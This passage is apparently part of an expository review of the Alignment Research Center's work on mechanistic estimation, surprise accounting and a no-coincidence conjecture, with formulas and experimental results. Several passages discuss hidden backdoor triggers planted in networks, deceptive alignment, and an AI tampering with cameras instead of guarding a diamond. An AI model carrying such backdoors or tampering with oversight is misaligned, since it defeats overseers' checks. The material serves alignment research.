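RC/M is another way to combine the three, and it can also be justified by the presumption of independence. It correctly gives 0 for this matrix, and its estimate is never negative when all the entries are nonnegative. Yet it fails the accuracy conditions over every natural distribution of matrices. Requiring accuracy therefore rules out a sensible estimator in favor of one that can give impossible answers. Christiano and colleagues concluded that accuracy was the wrong way to formalize unpredictable errors, but they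 didn't find a better one. ARC has since put more of its effort into estimators for particular kinds of network, such as the one by Wu and colleagues.

### Whether there is a theory to find

Vaintrob, a mathematician who spent about three months at ARC on a work trial, came to think the search for a general theory was misguided. He agreed that simple assumptions such as independence work surprisingly often in both statistics and number theory. But ARC wanted a single formal language that would include both statistical reasoning and proof, and he saw no evidence that one existed. The same kind of assumption can be useful in two fields without there being a theory that unites them. He accused ARC of a motte-and-bailey fallacy, in which people defend an ambitious claim by retreating to a modest one.

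He later withdrew part of this criticism after a conversation with the computer scientist Scott Aaronson. He had missed the role of ARC's no-coincidence principle, the idea that when a circuit behaves in a very surprising way, something in its structure explains why. Suppose that a circuit always outputs 0. It might contain a part that searches for counterexamples to the Riemann hypothesis and outputs 1 only if it finds one, in which case the explanation is a fact of pure mathematics. Or it might output 1 only when 100 random-looking bits are all zero, which has a probability of 2⁻¹⁰⁰ for any given input, so the explanation is statistical. If every surprising behavior has a reason, a language for stating the reasons would need to express both kinds, and looking for such a language is a real research problem.

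Vaintrob still has reservations. He considers twin primes a misleading example, because the important theorems about them don't combine logic and statistics in the way ARC intends. He also expects the most ambitious versions of the principle to fail because of known limits in logic and cryptography, and he doubts that heuristic explanations will help much against deception that is cryptographically hard to detect. At the time, he thought ARC's results were not yet strong enough to show that the approach was productive, and he wanted it to spend less time on universal questions and more on particular systems. The 2026 work on cumulant propagation is closer to what he asked for, since it deals with one type of network, but it assumes random weights, which trained networks do not have.

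## Testing heuristic estimates against random sampling

A heuristic estimate comes with no guarantee, so we need another way to tell a good estimator from a bad one. One option is to compare its estimate with a proof on a network small enough to check completely. Former ARC intern Gabriel Wu made a heuristic estimate for the networks that pick the largest of four numbers, and it comes much closer to the true accuracy than the cubic proof's guarantee of 0.953.

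But a method that guarantees nothing should easily beat a proof. Random sampling is much harder to beat, because its error doesn't depend on how complicated the network is. If we run one of these networks on a thousand random inputs, we will typically measure its accuracy to within 0.001. In 2025, ARC made sampling the standard for judging its own estimators.

### The matching sampling principle

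If we average the output of a network M with weights θ over N random inputs, the expected squared error is the variance of the output divided by N. With N = 1/ε², this is ε² times the variance, so ε = 0.01 corresponds to 10,000 runs. In its first version of the principle, ARC asks a mechanistic estimator to be at least this accurate in the same time, up to a constant factor. The estimator also receives advice π, which describes the network's structure and is at most a constant times as long as the weights.

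This version has a loophole, because the advice could state the average output. The estimator could then copy the exact answer without using any of the network's structure. To prevent this, ARC splits the input into two parts, a context c and a remainder x. Whoever writes the advice must finish before seeing c. The estimator must then estimate the average output over x for a randomly chosen c. If c has 100 bits, there are about 10³⁰ such averages, far too many to list in the advice.

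The *matching sampling principle* says that every architecture M has a mechanistic estimator G, and every choice of weights θ has advice π of length O(|θ|), such that for every ε > 0

$$\mathrm{Time}(G) = O\!\left(\frac{\mathrm{Time}(M_\theta)}{\varepsilon^2}\right),$$

$$\mathbb{E}_c\Big[\big(G(\theta,\pi,c,\varepsilon) - \mathbb{E}_x[M_\theta(c,x)]\big)^2\Big] \le \varepsilon^2\,\mathbb{E}_c\big[\mathrm{Var}_x[M_\theta(c,x)]\big].$$

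The error is an average over contexts because no short advice could make an estimator accurate on all of them. For example, the context c might be a program that M runs on x. An estimator accurate for every c would then have to predict the behavior of every possible program without advice about that program.

Nobody has proved the principle, and it isn't a fully formal conjecture, because "mechanistic" has no definition. ARC's argument for it starts with a circuit that takes 100 bits as input. A simple heuristic estimate puts the circuit's average output at 0.5, but the true average is 0.49. About 10,000 samples are enough to detect the difference. ARC reasons that such a large gap can't be an accident, so something in the circuit must cause it, and the advice can point to the cause.

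One possible cause is that different parts of the circuit share an input. For the circuit "(x₁ and x₂) and (x₂ and x₃)", assuming independence gives an average of 1/16, but the right answer is 1/8 because x₂ appears twice. Another is that only the first ten bits affect the output, and the circuit happens to output 1 on 49% of their 1,024 patterns. Nothing explains that 49%, but once the advice identifies the ten bits, the estimator can run the circuit on all 1,024 patterns and get the exact answer.

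If an estimator has time for only 512 runs, it should try 512 different patterns and assume that half of the remaining patterns give one and half give zero. Its typical error is then about 0.011, compared with 0.022 for 512 random runs. This improvement is modest, which is why ARC only asks estimators to match sampling in general. ARC expects an estimator that matches sampling on every network to do much better on networks with a lot of structure, such as trained ones, but this is a further hope that would not follow from the principle itself.

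Wu and colleagues call the broader conjecture "bold" and illustrate it with chess. Someone with a record of how two chess-playing networks were trained should be able to estimate how often one beats the other by reasoning about the rules and the strengths of the networks' strategies, without having them play.

The principle also doesn't require the estimator to check that the advice is true. ARC considers this acceptable, at least when the advice comes from an algorithm that observed the network's training. A version with checkable advice would have to allow more computation, by a factor of up to the length of the weights, which ARC doesn't expect to be feasible in practice. This matters for certificates because an outside party may have no reason to trust a developer's advice. False advice could make the estimate too high or too low, whereas in the proofs about permutation networks it could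 only lower the guaranteed accuracy.

### Random half-spaces and other products

ARC started with problems that involve no trained weights. One is to find the probability that a random point x in n-dimensional space has a nonnegative dot product with each of k random directions. This equals the probability that all k neurons of a one-layer ReLU network with random weights are active on input x.

Each neuron is active half the time, so the presumption of independence gives 2⁻ᵏ as the probability that all k neurons are active at once. For two neurons, the exact probability is (180° − the angle between their directions)/360°, which is 1/4 if the directions are perpendicular but 1/3 if the angle is 60°. Random directions in a high-dimensional space are nearly perpendicular, so each pair needs only a small correction. But there are many pairs, and larger groups need corrections too.

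ARC's estimator handles one direction at a time. It maintains a polynomial in x that is approximately 1 where x meets all the conditions so far and approximately 0 elsewhere. It multiplies this polynomial by the next condition, then replaces the result with its best low-degree approximation to keep the calculation manageable. The maximum degree is the largest d for which nᵈ is at most 1/ε². For example, when n = 100 and the estimator is compared with a million samples, the maximum degree is 3. Finding the best approximation by ordinary regression would take time proportional to 1/ε⁴, which is too slow. ARC reduced this to roughly 1/ε² by writing the polynomials in terms of Hermite polynomials, which are related to the Hermite coefficients used in covariance propagation.

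The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* extends the method to other averages of the form

$$\mathbb{E}_x\big[F(c_1,x)\,F(c_2,x)\cdots F(c_k,x)\big],$$

where the c's are random. If each factor is 1 when x satisfies a random 3-SAT clause and 0 otherwise, this is the fraction of true-or-false assignments that satisfy the whole formula. A clause fails for one assignment in eight, so presuming independence gives (7/8)ᵏ. Permanents of random matrices also fit this form, with x as a random choice of one column for each row. In each case the estimator multiplies in one factor at a time and then simplifies. It keeps whatever information about the product so far is most useful for the remaining factors, which it can work out because it knows their distribution.

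For half-spaces and 3-SAT, the estimators match or beat sampling, up to logarithmic factors. They are further behind sampling for the permanents of matrices of zeros and ones. The problem is trivial for matrices of 1s and −1s because the terms of the permanent are uncorrelated, so an estimator can calculate as many terms as it has time for and count the rest as zero.

These results come from working notes, not a finished paper. They also test only half of the principle. The problems have no trained weights, so there is no structure that advice would need to point out to the estimator. Success on them is therefore not evidence that every trained network has a short explanation.

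### Wide networks with random weights

The largest test so far uses cumulant propagation on fully connected networks with several layers of n neurons each. Wu and colleagues drew the weights independently from a normal distribution with variance 2/n and used standard normal inputs. One run of such a network takes time proportional to n², so random sampling with 1/ε² runs takes time proportional to n²/ε² to reach a mean squared error of O(ε²). They proved that their best estimator reaches the same error in time O(n/ε²), which is faster by a factor of n.

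The theorem applies to networks with a fixed number of layers and polynomial activation functions, when ε² is at most about 1/n². The estimator improves on sampling because its error falls quickly as it tracks more cumulants. Tracking them up to order K gives a mean squared error proportional to 1/nᴷ. At a width of 256 and K = 3, this error is about one in 17 million, ignoring constant factors, and sampling would need about 17 million runs to match it. Without the compressed storage described earlier, the estimator has only been proven to match sampling.

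The theorem doesn't cover the networks in the main experiments because the ReLU is not a polynomial. Wu and colleagues tested these networks using about 17 billion runs of each to find the true averages. At width 256 with two hidden layers, the best versions of the estimator outperformed sampling by a factor of around 1,000. With four hidden layers, they beat sampling at computing budgets spanning seven orders of magnitude, and sometimes matched its accuracy with less than 1/100 of the operations. Sampling that spreads the inputs out evenly improved on ordinary sampling by a factor of only one to ten.

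With eight hidden layers, the estimator did worse than sampling when it tracked cumulants up to order four. Wu and colleagues conjecture that its mean squared error grows with the number of layers L like (L/n)ᴷ, where n is the network's width, so at K = 3, doubling the number of layers would multiply the error by eight. Sampling's error does not grow this way with depth. The estimator also does poorly on narrow networks, where tracking more cumulants can make the estimate worse.

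The heuristic method often takes longer to run than sampling, although it was faster with two hidden layers. The comparison above counts arithmetic operations and excludes redundant ones in the current program that a better program could avoid. Wu and colleagues think more work on the software would close most of the gap, but they haven't shown this.

Comparing the estimator with sampling also helped improve the estimator. Wu and colleagues calculate variances and other repeated-neuron terms separately, and when K is odd they also track one extra total from the next order up. When they removed both refinements, the error no longer fell as the networks got wider, and the estimator did worse than sampling. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* says the group found these details only because its goal was to outperform sampling.

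### Rare events in random networks

The estimator's advantage is larger for rare events. Wu and colleagues replaced the last activation function with one that outputs 1 when its input exceeds 3 and 0 otherwise, so the average output is the probability that the input exceeds 3. They tracked cumulants up to order three, which took about as much computation as 5,695 runs.

When the probability of an event is far below 1/N, where N is the number of runs, ordinary sampling does worse on average than always guessing zero. It usually gives an estimate of zero, and when it does find an example, the estimate is at least 1/N, which is much too high. The cumulant estimator had a relative error of under 30% for probabilities of about one in 570,000, which is 100 times smaller than 1/N. It continued to beat every alternative tested until the probability was nearly 10,000 times smaller than 1/N. For much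 rarer events, no method did significantly better than guessing zero.

Most of the improvement over a simple bell curve comes from the third cumulants, because a little lopsidedness matters much more in the tails than in the middle. For example, a variable with mean 0, variance 1 and a third cumulant of 0.1 is roughly 45% more likely to exceed 3 than it would be under a bell curve. Wu and colleagues also tried measuring the third cumulants by sampling, which worked less well than deducing them from the weights.

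These results do not guarantee an accurate estimate for any particular network. The theorem bounds the squared error averaged over random weights. If that average is δ, at most 1% of random networks can have a squared error above 100δ, but the theorem does not identify which ones. It also gives no bound for weights that someone chose or trained. For example, an attacker could alter one neuron in a random network so that the neuron responds only to a secret trigger. Such networks are so rare among random networks that the estimator could be badly wrong about all of them without contradicting the theorem.

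### Rare outputs in trained language models

Trained networks are harder, and tests on them have so far used less ambitious methods. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, estimated how often three small transformers, with one, two and four layers, would each rank a particular token (a word or piece of a word) as the most likely continuation of a random input. They used eight kinds of input, including strings of hexadecimal characters and random English words, and drew each token independently.

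The researchers first ran each model about 4.3 billion times on each kind of input to find the true token probabilities. They then selected 256 tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000, and limited each estimation method to 65,536 runs. A random sample of that size would contain even the most common of these tokens less than once on average.

Two of their methods use importance sampling, which draws inputs from a different distribution q that makes the target token more common, and then corrects for the change. If p is the original distribution, M(x) is the model's top-ranked token and t is the target, then

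$$\Pr_{x\sim p}[M(x)=t] = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim q}\!\left[\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\,\mathbf{1}[M(x)=t]\right].$$

If an input is 1,000 times more common under q than under the original distribution, for example, finding the target there counts for a thousandth as much. One method favors input tokens that individually push the model toward the target. The other takes a random walk through complete inputs, which lets it find combinations of tokens that matter only together.

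The remaining two methods extrapolate from the model's activations. Quadratic logit decomposition records the last activations before the output scores on random inputs and splits each into two parts that are uncorrelated across the sample. It then assumes the parts are independent and combines every first part with every second part. With 65,536 samples, this gives about 4.3 billion combinations, enough to detect an event with a probability of one in a billion. The other method, a simple baseline, fits a bell curve to the gap between the target's score and the highest score.

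Both versions of importance sampling had lower average errors than quadratic logit decomposition, which in turn did better than the bell curve method. The bell curve method was barely better than giving the same estimate for every token. The random-walk version of importance sampling did best on larger models, probably because interactions between tokens matter more in them.

This is a setback for estimates based on independence, but importance sampling has to find inputs that produce the rare output, which is a weakness that matters for safety. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that outputs a cryptographic hash, a scrambled 256-bit code computed from its input. Finding an input with a particular hash is infeasible, but treating the hash as random gives a probability of 2⁻²⁵⁶ without any search. A search could also fail to find a well-hidden backdoor, although an estimate that presumes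 independence might miss it too.

The ranking also depends on how one scores the estimates. If the true probability is p and the estimate is q, Wu and Hilton's score is

$$\frac{p}{q} - \ln\frac{p}{q} - 1,$$

where lower is better. An estimate ten times too low scores 6.7, and one ten times too high scores 1.4. An estimate of zero has an infinite penalty, and many of the methods often gave zero. To get around this, Wu and Hilton adjusted each method's estimates with a formula that they had fitted to the true probabilities.

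In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (July 2026), Parulekar and Liu object that nobody would know the true probabilities in practice. They propose a scoring rule that gives an estimate of zero a large but finite penalty, and a new estimator that splits a rare event into a series of more common ones. For example, six successive steps with a probability of 1/10 each give a probability of one in a million. The estimator starts with plausible activations, keeps those closest to producing the target, generates variations on them, and repeats. This avoids having to find actual inputs.

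They tested the method on the same three models. When overestimates and underestimates were penalized about equally, it beat all of Wu and Hilton's methods on the one-layer and four-layer models and tied with quadratic logit decomposition on the two-layer model. When underestimates were penalized much more, quadratic logit decomposition beat it, because quadratic logit decomposition tends to overestimate. The importance-sampling methods often gave zero for the rarest tokens. In a safety certificate, an estimate that is somewhat too high is usually less dangerous than zero, so the method that won Wu and Hilton's tests is not necessarily the one to use.

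The new estimator is not mechanistic either, because it draws its activations from a distribution that Parulekar and Liu fitted to samples. They traced some of the estimator's worst underestimates to a poor fit in the tails, which contain the rare cases it was supposed to measure.

Both papers also study single-token outputs, which a developer could easily block. Wu and Hilton acknowledge that the behaviors people worry about involve long outputs or interaction with the outside world.

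### What changes after training

Cumulant propagation works on wide random networks because each neuron sums many small, unrelated contributions. Such sums nearly follow a bell curve, and only the simplest departures from it matter much. But training selects weights that work well together, so more complicated departures can become important.

The earlier example of three coin flips extends to larger groups. Suppose ten neurons each output 1 or −1, any nine of the outputs are independent, and the product of all ten is always 1. Tracking cumulants only up to order nine will miss this relationship. A layer of 1,000 neurons contains about 2.6 × 10²³ groups of ten, far too many to check without advice.

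The Alignment Research Center compares the work on random networks to the base case of a proof by induction. The inductive step would be an algorithm that updates the advice after each step of training, which the group expects to be much harder. The advice might list the important ways the trained network differs from a random one. Or it might describe a more structured distribution from which the trained weights look like a random draw, though the group doubts this idea works exactly as stated.

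In one small experiment, Wu and colleagues used a mechanistic estimate to train a network with eight neurons per layer to imitate a random network with 16 per layer. Ordinary training measures the difference between the two networks' outputs on random inputs and adjusts the smaller network's weights to reduce it. *Mechanistic distillation* instead uses covariance propagation to estimate the average difference directly from both networks' weights, and adjusts the smaller network's weights to reduce that estimate.

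This worked, but it was slightly less efficient than ordinary training with a similar amount of computation. One possible reason is that the estimator's accuracy guarantees no longer apply once training changes the weights. Another is that sampling errors tend to cancel over many steps, while an error in the mechanistic estimate may push the weights in the same direction each time. In 2022, Fischer and colleagues had used covariance propagation to train small models on tasks such as recognizing handwritten digits, so the method can be useful beyond random networks, although an estimate can be good enough for training without matching sampling.

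ARC has made the most progress toward matching sampling on trained networks with one very wide hidden layer, where the weights into that layer are random and only the weights from it to the output are trained. Cumulant propagation isn't expected to work here, because training could make the high-order cumulants the largest. ARC instead uses a polynomial in the inputs to approximate the part of the network before its final activation function. The advice contains the polynomial's coefficients, and it has room for all the ones the estimator needs as long as the hidden layer has more neurons than the number of samples the estimator is compared against.

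The estimator must then sum an infinite series to turn the coefficients into an average output. In 2025, ARC could do this by brute force if the hidden layer was enormous compared with the input, but it had no fast enough method for less extreme cases. In 2026, Wu and colleagues still listed trained networks as an open problem, along with inputs available only as examples, without a formula. A frontier language model presents both problems. It also has many trained layers and uses attention, and ARC has not shown that a mechanistic estimate beats sampling for any network with attention.

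## Judging whether an explanation is complete

A proof is finished once a checker accepts it. A heuristic explanation is never finished in this sense, because new information could still overturn it, so anyone who wants to rely on one needs a rule for when to stop looking for such information.

ARC's proposal is *surprise accounting*, which Hilton, one of its researchers, presented in 2024. An event with probability p has a surprise of log₂(1/p) bits, so a coin landing heads has a surprise of 1 bit and ten heads in a row have a surprise of 10 bits. ARC scores an explanation by adding two amounts:

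$$\text{total surprise} = \text{surprise of the explanation} + \text{surprise of the behavior given the explanation}.$$

The surprise of an explanation counts the facts it uses about the network that could easily have been different. The surprise of the behavior given the explanation measures how unlikely the behavior still is once we know those facts. These correspond, respectively, to the length of a proof and the looseness of its bound. Because both surprises are measured in bits, we can compare them to tell whether a longer explanation is worthwhile.

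### A circuit that always outputs TRUE

Hilton's example is a circuit with eight inputs. Its top and bottom halves are each a tree of seven AND and OR gates over all eight inputs, and a final gate combines them. Some of the wires pass through NOT gates. The circuit looks random, but it outputs TRUE for every combination of inputs.

With no explanation, we presume that each of the 2⁸ = 256 inputs is equally likely to give TRUE or FALSE, independently of the others. The chance of getting TRUE for every input is then 2⁻²⁵⁶, so the total surprise is 256 bits.

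The easiest thing to notice is that the final gate is an OR. This costs 1 bit, because it could have been an AND. An OR gate outputs TRUE on three quarters of random inputs, so the total falls to

$$1 + 256\log_2(1/0.75) = 1 + 106.25 = 107.25 \text{ bits}.$$

The NOT gates also follow a pattern. Every gate input in the top half has a counterpart in the bottom half. In the leftmost layer, exactly one of each pair passes through a NOT gate, so the two have opposite values and a correlation of −1. In every later layer, either both inputs pass through a NOT gate or neither does.

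We have not yet looked for a pattern in the AND and OR gates, so we presume that each type is equally likely. If two matching gates in the leftmost layer are of different types, their outputs are still exact opposites. Two ANDs are never both TRUE, while two ORs are both TRUE half the time. This averages to a quarter, the same as for two unrelated coin flips. The correlation is therefore −1 half the time and effectively 0 the other half, for an average of −0.5. It halves again at each later layer and reaches −0.125 at the final gate. The chance of TRUE rises to 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.125 = 0.78125. Checking the 15 pairs costs 15 bits, so the total is

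$$16 + 256\log_2(1/0.78125) = 16 + 91.17 = 107.17 \text{ bits}.$$

The last pattern is that the bottom half has an OR wherever the top half has an AND, and vice versa. By De Morgan's laws, "not (a and b)" means the same as "(not a) or (not b)", so the bottom half computes the negation of the top half. A statement or its negation is always true, so once we've checked the seven pairs of gates, which takes 7 bits, nothing about the output remains surprising.

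| What we have noticed | Surprise of explanation | Surprise given explanation | Total | A proof? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 256 | 256 | No |
| Final OR gate | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 | No |
| Pattern of NOT gates as well | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 | No |
| Pattern of AND and OR gates as well | 23 | 0 | 23 | Yes |

Running the circuit on all 256 inputs would also prove that it always outputs TRUE. But each run would come out TRUE for no apparent reason, so the 256 bits of surprise would only move from the behavior to the explanation. Surprise accounting therefore distinguishes a proof that explains the behavior from one that only confirms it. The best explanation also need not be a proof. If the circuit computed a cryptographic hash, ARC would not expect to do better than treating its output as random.

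Describing the pattern of NOT gates takes 15 bits and saves 15.08, so the pattern is barely worth pointing out on its own, but the 23-bit explanation depends on it. This could be a problem in practice because ARC hopes to find explanations by gradient descent, which follows small improvements and could easily stall at a step like this one.

### When to stop

ARC's stopping rule compares the total surprise with the amount of optimization that produced the behavior. If the two match, there is no reason to expect a better explanation.

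Hilton built the circuit by choosing the gates in the top half at random, copying them to the bottom half in negated form, and joining the halves with an OR. This fixed 23 yes-or-no choices that a random circuit would leave open, so someone drawing circuits at random would need about 2²³, or 8.4 million, attempts to get one with this symmetry. An explanation that uses 107 bits must therefore be missing something, while one that uses 23 bits, matching the number of fixed choices, is probably complete. Hilton acknowledges that his construction might have been redundant in some way or that another pattern might have arisen by chance.

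Judging whether an explanation is complete is difficult because we need to know how the network was selected. Hilton knew because he built the circuit. Someone who believed the circuit had taken 107 bits of optimization would have stopped at the pattern of NOT gates and concluded that the circuit outputs FALSE on about 22% of inputs.

The size of a network gives an upper limit on the optimization. The circuit has 15 gates that could each be AND or OR, and 30 places that could each have a NOT gate, so it takes 45 bits to describe. We can use this limit to reject the 107-bit explanations without knowing how Hilton built the circuit, but we could not use it to determine whether a 40-bit explanation was complete.

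For a trained network, ARC expects to build the explanation during training, partly to account for any backdoors. This limits who can use the rule, since an outside auditor who receives only the finished weights has just the upper limit. David Matolcsi, a theoretical researcher at ARC from October 2023 to January 2025, thinks ARC would also see it as possibly fatal to its plans if a company no longer trained models from scratch and only added training to an old one. He thinks ARC might then have to ask the company to start again.

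### Three trained networks

ARC's *AlgZoo*, a collection of very small trained networks, uses the stopping rule to define full understanding. The total surprise of the estimate must be as low as the number of bits of optimization used to select the network. The networks in ARC's main examples read a list of numbers and output the position of the second largest.

The smallest network has ten parameters, takes two numbers as input, and makes a mistake on about one in 13,000 inputs. Its output is a different linear function of the inputs in each of six regions. ARC checked the signs of all ten parameters and whether four of them were larger than 1 in absolute value, which took 14 bits. In four regions, it checked which input had the larger coefficient, which took another 4 bits. In the other two, it checked that the coefficients were equal to within one part in 2¹¹, which took 22 bits. The total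 is about 40 bits, and the resulting estimate of the error rate is almost exact.

ARC thinks 40 bits plausibly matches the amount of optimization, because training probably had to make those coefficients nearly equal, but ARC has not measured this. If each parameter takes 32 bits to store, the upper limit is 320 bits, eight times as many as the explanation uses.

ARC says it "more-or-less" fully understands a network with 32 parameters, but it does not fully understand one with 432 parameters that reads ten numbers. It has worked out roughly what five of the larger network's 16 neurons compute, such as the largest number so far or the largest excluding one recent number. Using the same idea, ARC designed a network by hand that is 99% accurate, compared with 95.3% for the trained one. ARC considers this progress, as most interpretability researchers would, but calls the explanation incomplete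 because it does not yield an adequate estimate of the trained network's accuracy. Most of the other 11 neurons have dense connections, and ARC has not dealt with the errors in its approximations.

Checking every linear region would not help with deeper networks, because the number of regions grows exponentially with depth and the surprise of the checks would soon exceed the number of bits in the weights. ARC now focuses more on whether its estimates match sampling. It considers this easier than full understanding, though even matching sampling would be a major breakthrough for the 432-parameter network.

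### What a bit measures

Statisticians have long used similar scores to choose between models. The minimum description length principle favors the model for which the description of the model, plus the description of the data given the model, is shortest. ARC compares its score to the Bayesian information criterion, which for a model with k parameters fitted to n observations is, in bits,

$$\frac{k}{2}\log_2 n + \log_2\frac{1}{L},$$

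where L is the probability that the fitted model gives to the data. The first term penalizes complexity and the second penalizes poor fit.

The shortest description of a circuit's outputs may not explain them. If a circuit outputs TRUE for all 256 inputs, the shortest description of its outputs is "always TRUE". That is a good model of the data, but it ignores the circuit, so it doesn't explain why this particular circuit always outputs TRUE.

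As with the statistical criteria, more data can justify a more complex explanation. Suppose we have seen only 50 of the circuit's outputs, all TRUE. Noticing the final OR gate gives a total of 1 + 50 × 0.415 = 21.8 bits, which is less than the 23 bits for the full symmetry. From 54 outputs on, the symmetry explanation has the lower total. This matters because we don't know in advance whether a real network always behaves well. ARC suggests finding the best explanation for what sampling shows, such as "TRUE on at least 99% of inputs", and then using it to predict the network's behavior on other inputs. Here, the 23-bit explanation would show that the circuit outputs TRUE on every input, including untested ones.

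The number of bits also depends on what the circuit might have been. Noticing the OR gate takes 1 bit only if AND and OR were the only possibilities and equally likely. With a third equally likely gate type, it would take 1.58 bits. ARC acknowledges that its choice of alternatives was somewhat arbitrary and that this is an obstacle to formalizing the method. An estimator can also contain information that the total leaves out. If one of its built-in options is to run the circuit on every input, choosing that option takes 1 bit and leaves no surprise. The total of 1 bit then looks far better than 23. Totals are comparable only if the estimator and the alternatives stay fixed.

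The same accounting determines when a lookup table is an acceptable explanation. Suppose a network has memorized a thousand random yes-or-no facts. A table of them takes 1,000 bits, and ARC considers the table good enough if no explanation takes fewer. If the network instead classifies a thousand numbers as even or odd, the table still takes 1,000 bits, but an explanation of how the network uses the last digit could take far fewer.

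### Facts that the weights cannot justify

A language model that continues "Barack" with "Obama" has learned a fact that no deduction from its weights could justify. The fact comes from American political history, so an explanation of the model has to take it as given. Matolcsi calls such facts *empirical regularities*. In 2025, after leaving ARC, he argued that they were probably where ARC's project would fail.

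He worries about what an explanation should be allowed to assume. If it can assume anything that was common in the training data, it can also assume that the model behaves well whenever someone asks it to. That assumption would explain every safety test the model passed, but it would not rule out deceptive alignment.

As Matolcsi describes it, ARC planned to score explanations by how much important behavior they accounted for, rather than set a threshold for completeness, and to limit the search to some percentage of the computation used in training. He doubts that the search would use this computation well. Suppose a model has learned that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth, but has no theory that connects them. By most measures, an explanation that derives both from gravity is better than one that lists them separately. But a search that favors such explanations might have to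 rediscover Newton's theory, and could reach its computation limit before finding anything related to deception. Restricting the search to "what the model knows" would prevent this, but Matolcsi is not sure that the phrase can be defined.

Explanations that refer to goals raise a similar problem. We can predict that a shop will have food tomorrow because its employees are competent and want to stock the shelves, without knowing how they do it. But suppose an AI guards a diamond, and we explain the camera footage by saying that the AI is competent and wants the cameras to show a diamond. That explanation would be true whether the AI protects the diamond or tampers with the cameras.

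An ARC researcher, giving a personal view, replied that the group could aim for a more limited formal framework, one good enough to apply convincingly to neural networks. Matolcsi answered that even this would probably require solving the problem of empirical regularities. After discussing it with others, the researcher conceded that Matolcsi was "basically right" about realistic uses in alignment, because any model that posed a realistic risk would have learned from real-world data. They had found only one possible exception, estimating the probability of a formally defined catastrophe on formally defined inputs, and did not find it especially compelling. A generative model could supply such inputs, but it too would have learned from real data. The researcher still thought the problem of empirical regularities was no harder than formalizing heuristic explanations.

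In 2025, ARC was prepared to take some logical facts as given, such as a chess queen being worth nine pawns. In 2026, someone who had recently returned to ARC, apparently Christiano, described its bolder aim of explaining everything that follows from computation alone, including how much a chess program's chances of winning fall when it loses its queen. Only facts about data from an unknown source can now be taken as given, and simpler ones are preferable. "Obama follows Barack" is very simple, but a search for simple premises should not choose "This model behaves well whenever asked", which is about as complicated as the model itself.

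On this view, ARC no longer has to decide which parts of the model's computation to explain. A single explanation, roughly as long as the weights, would cover all the structure that training put into the model, and the estimator would handle unstructured details by running longer. ARC would still have to choose which facts about the data to model, and it hopes to learn roughly the same facts as the AI does.

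This is a clearer answer than Matolcsi had in 2025, but it requires ARC to explain far more, which ARC cannot yet do for a network with 432 parameters. It also assumes that every computational behavior has an explanation. ARC researcher Winer wrote in 2026 that the group did not fully understand any nontrivial case of identifying structure and turning it into advice. *Returning to ARC* includes separating what a model has learned about the world from how it computes among its ambitious goals, and puts the chance of achieving those goals before broadly superhuman AI makes ARC's work obsolete at about 10%.

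## Whether every surprising behavior has an explanation that can be checked

ARC's approach only works if there are explanations to find. ARC expects them because of the no-coincidence principle, which it took from mathematics. Gowers (2023), in *What Makes Mathematicians Believe Unproved Mathematical Statements?*, asked why mathematicians are so confident about some unproved statements. For example, they believe that each digit makes up a tenth of the decimal expansion of π, although nobody has even ruled out that every digit is a 0 or a 1 from some point on. Computers have calculated 62.8 trillion digits without turning up a pattern. Gowers also argues that if some digit were too common, there would have to be a reason, and almost any reason he can imagine would have shown up within the first million digits.

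The first step relies on the principle in its original form, which is that any "apparently outrageous coincidence" in mathematics has a reason. One of his examples is

$$e^{\pi\sqrt{163}} = 262537412640768743.99999999999925\ldots$$

The number e^(π√163) is within a millionth of a millionth of a whole number. Numbers of this form usually have fractional parts spread evenly between 0 and 1, so this would be very unlikely by chance. Number theorists can explain it by writing the number as a series that starts with the whole number 640320³ + 744 and continues with extremely small terms. Because those terms are so small, the decimal part begins with a run of nines, and because they aren't zero, the run ends.

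The reason for a surprising pattern can be a heuristic argument rather than a proof. Of the 24 odd primes below 100, 13 leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 4 and 11 leave a remainder of 1, and primes of the first kind usually remain more numerous as the count continues. Mathematicians can explain this bias heuristically, but can prove it only by assuming strong forms of the Riemann hypothesis. The example comes from the Alignment Research Center's *A computational no-coincidence principle* (2025), in which Eric Neyman proposes a formal version of Gowers's idea.

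Many true statements need no reason to be true, because we would expect them to be true anyway. In an answer published by Edge, Freeman Dyson gives an example that he thinks is true but unprovable: reversing the digits of a power of two never gives a power of five. If the digits behave randomly, the chance of a match falls about tenfold with each extra digit, so it would not be surprising if no match existed.

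Gowers applies his principle only to sufficiently natural statements, which leaves a lot to mathematical taste. Hilton prefers to count the bits needed to specify a statement. There are 1,024 statements that take 10 bits to specify, so if each has a 1% chance of being true, about ten will be true by chance. A coincidence needs an explanation only when it is far too unlikely for the number of alternatives to account for it. Nobody has proved that such coincidences always have reasons. Doron Zeilberger's *Opinion 90* describes the belief that they do as unproved and unprovable, and compares it to belief in God.

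### ARC's conjecture

ARC restricts the principle to reversible circuits so that it becomes a statement that is definitely true or false. Every gate in such a circuit gives different outputs for different inputs, so the circuit as a whole only shuffles the possible strings of bits. One such gate is the Toffoli gate, which flips its third bit when its first two are both 1.

For a reversible circuit C on 3n bits, let P(C) be the property that no input ending in n zeros gives an output ending in n zeros. The *computational no-coincidence conjecture* is that there is a verifier V, running in polynomial time, that takes C and an advice string π and satisfies two conditions:

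- For every C with property P, there is some π, of length polynomial in the size of C, for which V(C, π) = 1.
- For 99% of random reversible circuits C, no such π exists.

"Polynomial" means growing no faster than some fixed power of the circuit's size. ARC thinks advice barely longer than the circuit itself would probably be enough.

P is a very surprising property for a circuit to have. Take n = 10, so that the circuit has 30 bits. There are 2²⁰, or about a million, inputs that end in ten zeros. If the circuit shuffles strings at random, each has a 1 in 1,024 chance of giving an output that also ends in ten zeros, so we expect about 1,024 hits. The chance of no hits at all is

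$$\left(1 - \tfrac{1}{1024}\right)^{2^{20}} \approx e^{-1024},$$

or about 10⁻⁴⁴⁵. For general n it is about e^(−2ⁿ). Some circuits do have P, of course. A circuit that flips every bit turns the final zeros into ones, and flipping just one of the last n bits and otherwise leaving it alone works too. But in both cases we can see why there are no hits, and ARC conjectures that there is always something to point to.

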